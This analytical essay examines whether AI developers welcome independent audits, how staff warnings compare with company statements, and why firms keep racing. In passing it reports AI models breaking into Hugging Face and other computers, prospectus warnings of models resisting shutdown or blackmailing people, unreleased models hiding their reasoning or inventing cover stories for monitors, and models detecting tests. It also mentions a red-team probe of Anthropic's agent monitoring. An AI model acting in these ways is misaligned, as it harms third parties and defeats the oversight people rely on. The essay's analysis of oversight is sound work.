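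A company can also look for a lenient reviewer. Brundage and colleagues propose making this harder through standard terms for every audit, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want new ways of paying auditors, because an auditor who depends on a company's fees may hesitate to upset it. METR took no fee from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits for the investigation. But METR still needs companies to invite it back, and its remarks about drafting show that this can influence an unpaid reviewer.

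Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend putting reviewers inside the company, with the same access as employees who do similar work. METR first tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The exercise uncovered several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, because a company's models and safeguards change too fast for occasional visits. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and keep editorial control, and the developer could remove only sensitive information.

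They propose that the developer then publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and later report its progress. Without these disclosures, it is hard to tell whether a review changed anything. OpenAI announced stricter monitoring on 18 August, two days after the reviewers' last visit, but it had begun tightening security in July and the reviewers weren't assessing its repairs. It is also unclear whether METR's review influenced Anthropic's decision in November to declare that it had crossed its research threshold.

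Inviting a friendly or narrow review is poor evidence of open-mindedness, because self-deceived companies also expect to do well in one. Suppose 90% of honest companies and 80% of self-deceived ones would invite such a review. An observer who starts with a 50% probability that a company is self-deceived should lower it only to 47% after an invitation. Granting unrestricted access would be more revealing. If 40% of honest companies but only 10% of self-deceived ones would grant it, the observer should lower the probability from 50% to 20% when a company grants access. A refusal should raise it only to 60%, since on these invented figures most honest companies would refuse too.

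### Good reasons to refuse

An honest company has several reasons to be wary of reviewers. A reviewer with an employee's access can leak a model or a password, or accidentally let a thief in. Reviewers may also see training methods that competitors would want. Their notes can become evidence in a lawsuit, which is a concern for a company whose models have just broken into someone else's computers. Some reviewers also aren't very good, and if they misread a log and publish the mistake, the company may spend months correcting it.

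Companies in other industries face similar problems and still admit outsiders. Charnock and colleagues point to on-site inspections in nuclear power, banking and meat production. They suggest that AI developers vet evaluators, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they can take out of the building. Developers and evaluators could also agree in advance how to redact sensitive findings and what to do if a court demands them. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. A developer that opens its files to an investor but calls them too sensitive for a vetted safety reviewer should be able to explain why it treats the two differently.

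If a refusal is sincere, the company's reason should fit what it is refusing, and the company should accept a precaution that addresses that reason. OpenAI's limit on quotations fits its concern about trade secrets, because the reviewers could still read the agents' reasoning in full. Its refusal to let them run the main model also looks genuine, because OpenAI had begun shutting the model down several days before the agreement and its own staff had also lost access.

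Trade secrets are a weaker explanation for the questions that OpenAI excluded. They may be a reason not to publish how a monitoring system works, but they don't explain why a reviewer already in the building can't judge whether it worked. A shortage of time is a better explanation, because OpenAI planned the first visit to last two days and its own investigation was still under way. That explanation gets weaker as the months pass. If OpenAI later lets outsiders examine its safeguards and its response to the early warnings, the narrow scope in July will look like a result of haste. If it keeps inviting people to study its models but not its own decisions, avoidance becomes a more likely explanation.

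Legal risk can give a company a reason for secrecy in the cases where review matters most. A company may reasonably ask its lawyers how to handle a damaging finding, but not cancel a review because there might be one. OpenAI also used the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was there to assist the company's lawyers, which can be useful without being independent review.

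### Pledges and audit laws

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators access like that of its employees. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which committed them to much less. When Charnock and colleagues reviewed the field that month, they identified only two embedded assessments, METR's at Anthropic in March and the Hugging Face investigation, both of which predated the pledges.

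The pledges leave a lot unsettled, including who picks the evaluators, whether they can publish a finding the company dislikes, and how much they will see. Access differed even between METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August *Risk Report*. The pledges will be easier to believe once evaluators have published something under them, along with a list of what they asked to see but couldn't.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed at the end of September also provides for outside auditors. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company can still drop its auditor if the arrangement becomes uncomfortable, although critics can then quote the company's promise.

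Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year, so a developer can't skip the audit in a year when it expects bad news. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the audit covers compliance with the law, which among other things requires the developer to write and publish its own safety framework. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company had complied with the law, even if the company's framework was too weak to prevent another incident.

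## What AI company staff say and what their companies say

AI developers' employees know things that their companies never show outside reviewers, and in 2026 many of these employees began to speak publicly. If staff are much more worried than their company admits, outsiders might suspect the company of lying or of deceiving itself. But executives at the leading AI companies have also issued alarming public warnings, so it is hard to tell how much staff and companies differ.

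### Warnings from staff

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. One version of the letter lists 1,171 signatories.

The AI company employees who signed the open letter asked for a way to slow AI development later, if necessary, though Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that they wanted the government to slow it. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that the careful wording attracted signatures because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to slow down. The letter therefore doesn't show how many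 of them thought their own employer was moving too fast.

It also doesn't show what share of staff were worried. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories came from nearly a dozen companies. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, so even if every signatory had worked there, they would have made up only 22% of its staff.

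The letter is also poor evidence of a gap between private and public views, because the companies agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies issued supportive statements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, but he said in an interview published the same day that the industry might have to slow down, according to AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026).

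On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic. He had worked at both companies on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". Kim notes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that he left before his stock options vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right.

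A New York Times report carried by The Irish Times quotes two Anthropic employees' messages about Coxon in a group chat. "It's what we've all been saying," wrote one. "It's just public-facing now." These messages are the most direct evidence of a gap between private and public statements, but there are only two of them, and "all" may have meant the people in that chat. The report also drew on interviews with a dozen employees at several companies. Six people said that some workers were urging executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards.

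On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' unreleased models could be safely released, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. These people said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

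Mills had a substantial number of sources, but their accounts of what "many" employees thought don't establish how many did. Some of the sources may not have worked at the two companies. If they are right about the tests, the companies have records that would settle part of the matter.

### Executives warn too

Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could cause "grievous harm to the world". Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that in September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%. In an essay a year later, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. Altman also told employees at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, so on this point he said much the same in private as in public.

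| Question | Some staff | Their executives or companies |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe? | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic: over 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade (The Irish Times) | Amodei: 25% that things go "really, really badly" (Mint) |
| Is AI developing too fast? | Yes | Amodei and Altman: yes |
| Can the newest models be released safely? | Many doubt it, according to sources (Mills) | Anthropic: it may slow down or hold models back, even at a cost |
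| Should companies stop training new models? | Some say yes | Amodei: no |

Amodei's estimate looks higher than Hubinger's, but it includes severe misuse and the breakdown of social systems, while Hubinger's covers only human extinction and is a minimum. Still, Amodei has not been telling the public that AI is safe.

Amodei sounds more reassuring about what Anthropic can achieve. In a second essay, published on 30 November 2026 and quoted by Zvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that "with the right choices" people could make the risks of AI "very small". He could believe this and still put the overall risk at 25% if he expects some wrong choices. Suppose the right choices would reduce the risk to 2%. If wrong choices always led to catastrophe, an overall risk of 25% would require a 23% chance that people make them. If wrong choices led to catastrophe half the time,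 the chance would be 48%. The two statements are 14 months apart, though, and he may have changed his mind in between.

Staff and companies are often talking about different models. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argued that the company's models that summer posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe, and its August 2026 report covered models that existed in July. Mills's sources worried about unreleased models they described as far more powerful. An employee could agree with both risk reports and still be frightened by what the company was training next. To show a contradiction, critics would need internal and public judgements of the same danger from the same model, made at around the same time.

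The companies' replies to Mills did not create such a contradiction either. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work lay ahead. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that employees had these doubts.

A more awkward example for Anthropic is its letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had broken into other people's computers. Anthropic wrote that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The critic Nathan Calvin pointed to the letter in the exchange that Zvi covered in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company later walked the letter back. Anthropic may have learned more, or it may have been too quick to blame the test set-up instead of the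 model. Its internal discussion from the week it wrote the letter would help to show which.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, before listing on Nasdaq in November. US law allows investors to sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus, so it may be a good place to find out what a company really believes.

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted about 38 pages to risk when it listed in June. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models might resist being shut down or blackmail people, and that insurers might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe. It also said that its models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate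 and safeguard them properly, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

But the law gives companies a stronger reason to include a risk than to describe its size accurately. A company can be held liable for leaving out a danger that later materialises, but it is rarely penalised for mentioning one that doesn't. The securities-law scholar John Coffee told Hindustan Times (*Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*) that approved disclosures limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. Anthropic had also talked about catastrophic risk for years, so its lawyers could hardly have left it out of the disclosures. They would probably have insisted on a warning whether its executives privately thought the chance of catastrophe was 1% or 30%.

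Readers disagree about how alarming the prospectus is. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) calls it an extraordinary document that warns investors the company is playing with fire. Zvi read the relevant parts closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and thought the prospectus played down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats misalignment as an ordinary engineering problem. The section's length can't settle the disagreement, since much of it covers topics such as competition and the loss of key staff.

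Specific factual statements are more useful, because a company can be caught if they are false. The Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes a draft in which Anthropic acknowledged that its models may know when it is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Anthropic had already listed this problem in its August *Risk Report*. A company that tells safety researchers and investors the same unwelcome fact is at least not adjusting it to the audience.

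The prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. In his November essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which many outlets reported as news (e.g. Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Anthropic presented the same delay to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership. It argues that outsiders can't check the dates because they never saw the original schedule, but accepts that Anthropic postponed something, since lying about it in a prospectus would have been legally dangerous.

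### Why they keep going

The remaining gap is mostly between what executives say they believe about the danger and what they do. If they believe what they say, it is fair to ask why they keep building more capable models.

Anthropic's pretraining delay narrowed the gap a little. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving over 100 more, and would delay pretraining again in January if its protections were still inadequate. It was also trying out a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research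 meant to make the next one more capable.

These steps require some sacrifice, but Anthropic kept selling its models. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. In one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. That week may be unrepresentative, and some safety work depends more on staff than on computing power. Even so, 6% seems low for a company that considers the danger so serious.

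A competitive trap could explain this without anyone deceiving themselves. Suppose a company values the outcome at 10 if it and its rival both slow down, 8 if it races while the rival slows, 4 if both race, and 0 if it slows while the rival races. If the chance the rival will slow down is *p*, the expected value of slowing is 10*p* and that of racing is 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Slowing is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A company that puts the chance at 60% will race, even though it knows both would do better if both slowed down.

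The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more elaborate model of the race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be, and how uncertain the prize is. Both sides may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear betrayal, or the laggard may race while the leader pauses. Fear of betrayal is reasonable because an agreement to slow down would be hard to check. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

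The executives' public statements fit the trap fairly well. Signatories of the July letter said competitive pressure discouraged any company from slowing down alone. Companies also feared that an agreement among themselves could break antitrust law, and Amodei asked the government for a waiver to allow such an agreement.

A company that sincerely wants to escape the trap should also welcome laws that bind it along with everyone else. In his second essay, Amodei proposes letting authorities block training as well as releases, and making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He would also leave states room to pass stricter rules in many areas. But Calvin had criticised an earlier draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress because it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government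 to block a dangerous system. The essay is a better sign of sincerity than the draft, but how hard Anthropic lobbies for the parts that would cost it money will be stronger evidence than either.

A company could still deceive itself by adopting the convenient belief that the world is safer if it keeps building AI. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance of catastrophe can consistently keep building AI if he believes that stopping would raise the chance to 26%. Continuing is harder to defend if stopping would lower it to 20%. Safety tests provide almost no evidence about which number is right. Zvi argues that Amodei has to believe careful work can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry by example makes no sense otherwise.

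Anthropic's cloud computing contracts also give its executives a motive to keep training models. Zvi quotes The Wall Street Journal as reporting that the company owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, most of it under agreements it can't cancel. An executive who concluded that Anthropic should stop training would also have to explain what to do with the computing it had already agreed to buy.

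Amodei has partly answered this charge. He wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because that is far longer than America's lead over China, he thinks it would probably need an international agreement. He would pause first and try to negotiate one. People can honestly disagree about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe, but Amodei's promise would be easier to believe if he had said which evidence would change his mind. Without that, Anthropic would have to notice for itself that it no longer believed in its strategy, which a self-deceived company would struggle to do.

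Ordinary dissent explains some of the rest. If 5% of Anthropic's employees thought the company should stop training, that would be about 265 people, enough to give a reporter many sources. Any large company has employees who think management is making a terrible mistake, and they are sometimes wrong. Dissent doesn't explain the general worry about AI, which co-founders and chief scientists share, but it could well explain the calls to stop training.

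The trap seems the best explanation for most of the gap, since the companies describe it openly and have asked for help in escaping it. They may still be deceiving themselves about whether their own participation makes the world safer. AI executives have heard the warnings, as Exxon's did, but unlike Exxon's they repeat many of them in public. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which sounds more like what happened at NASA.

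### Who talks to reporters

Anonymous sources choose to speak, and the most worried employees have the strongest reason to. Suppose 10% of a company's staff are alarmed, and each of them is 20 times as likely as a calm colleague to talk to a reporter. About 69% of the reporter's sources will be alarmed. At a company where half the staff are alarmed, about 95% will be. A reporter with 24 sources would hear from about 17 alarmed people at the first company and 23 at the second, and might write much the same article about both, even though alarm is five times as common at the second.

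The video testimonies collected by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, have the same problem, because people have to agree to appear on camera. The BBC has reported on staff who dismiss the warnings of extinction. Their views deserve the same caution, since reporters found these staff in much the same way, and they have jobs and shares to protect.

Safety researchers are also prominent among those who speak out. Hubinger works on safety, as does Julie Steele, an OpenAI researcher who called for companies to slow down. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February with a public note, reported by The New Indian Express, on how hard it was to let the company's values govern its actions. Safety researchers know more about the tests than most of their colleagues, but many took the job because they were already worried. Coxon's case is more informative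 in this respect because he worked on making models more capable.

Some employees are organising as well as informing the public. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, and one of its founders has urged those who stay in their jobs to use their leverage. This is legitimate, but someone trying to change a company's policy has a reason to tell reporters the most alarming things she knows. Talk of models too powerful to release can also make the companies that built them look impressive, and their employees often own shares. On 60 Minutes in November 2025, Amodei faced the accusation that Anthropic's warnings were marketing. He replied that people could already verify some of the company's claims and that others would depend on the future (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*).

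Other pressures keep worried people quiet. An employee who leaves early may lose unvested shares, as Coxon lost his options. Confidentiality agreements prevent staff from describing the tests that frightened them, so they can often say they are worried but not why. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the agreements. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told The New York Times that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too extreme.

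Companies also have legal reasons for silence. Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times' questions about its prospectus, citing the rules on what a company may say while selling shares. Those rules make its silence that autumn hard to interpret, although they did not stop Amodei from publishing his September essay, three months after Anthropic confidentially filed to list its shares.

These distortions bias the picture in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Fifty anonymous sources would therefore not be much better than two dozen if reporters found them the same way.

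### Asking everyone

An anonymous quarterly survey of all staff, run by an outside body, would remove much of the guesswork about what they think. Each survey could include the same few questions, such as whether the company should release its best unreleased model under the current safeguards and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Publishing the answers by team and seniority would show whether managers were less worried than the people who run the tests, as they were at NASA. Asking executives to predict the results beforehand would show whether they knew what their staff thought.

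The response rate of a staff survey would matter a great deal. If 40% of staff replied and 60% of those opposed a release, the true share of opponents could be anywhere from 24% to 84%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. If 90% replied and the same proportion of them were opposed, the range would narrow to 54% to 64%. Once investors began to read the results, employees who own shares might also think about the share price before answering.

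The closest existing example is a 2023 survey by the research organisation AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Respondents worked in universities as well as companies, and only about 15% of those invited took part. The survey shows that this kind of worry was common among AI researchers well before the events of 2026, but it can't show whether staff at any particular company disagree with what that company says.

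Whistleblowers can provide documents that a survey of staff opinion would not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Employees in other roles get less protection, and the public will not normally see the reports. The state's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027. A rise in reports could mean that a company has become more dangerous or that its employees have become more willing to speak.

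Courts can order a company to hand over documents that no employee chose to leak. Lawsuits against tobacco companies released millions of pages, including internal research on smoking that the companies had contradicted in public. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified about a 2023 memo to the board in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Outsiders learned about the memo two years later, and it concerned how Altman dealt with colleagues rather than how OpenAI judged the risk of a model. Court records can show what executives wrote to one another before they knew anyone else would read it, but the records usually cover only what the parties are fighting about and become public long after the decision.
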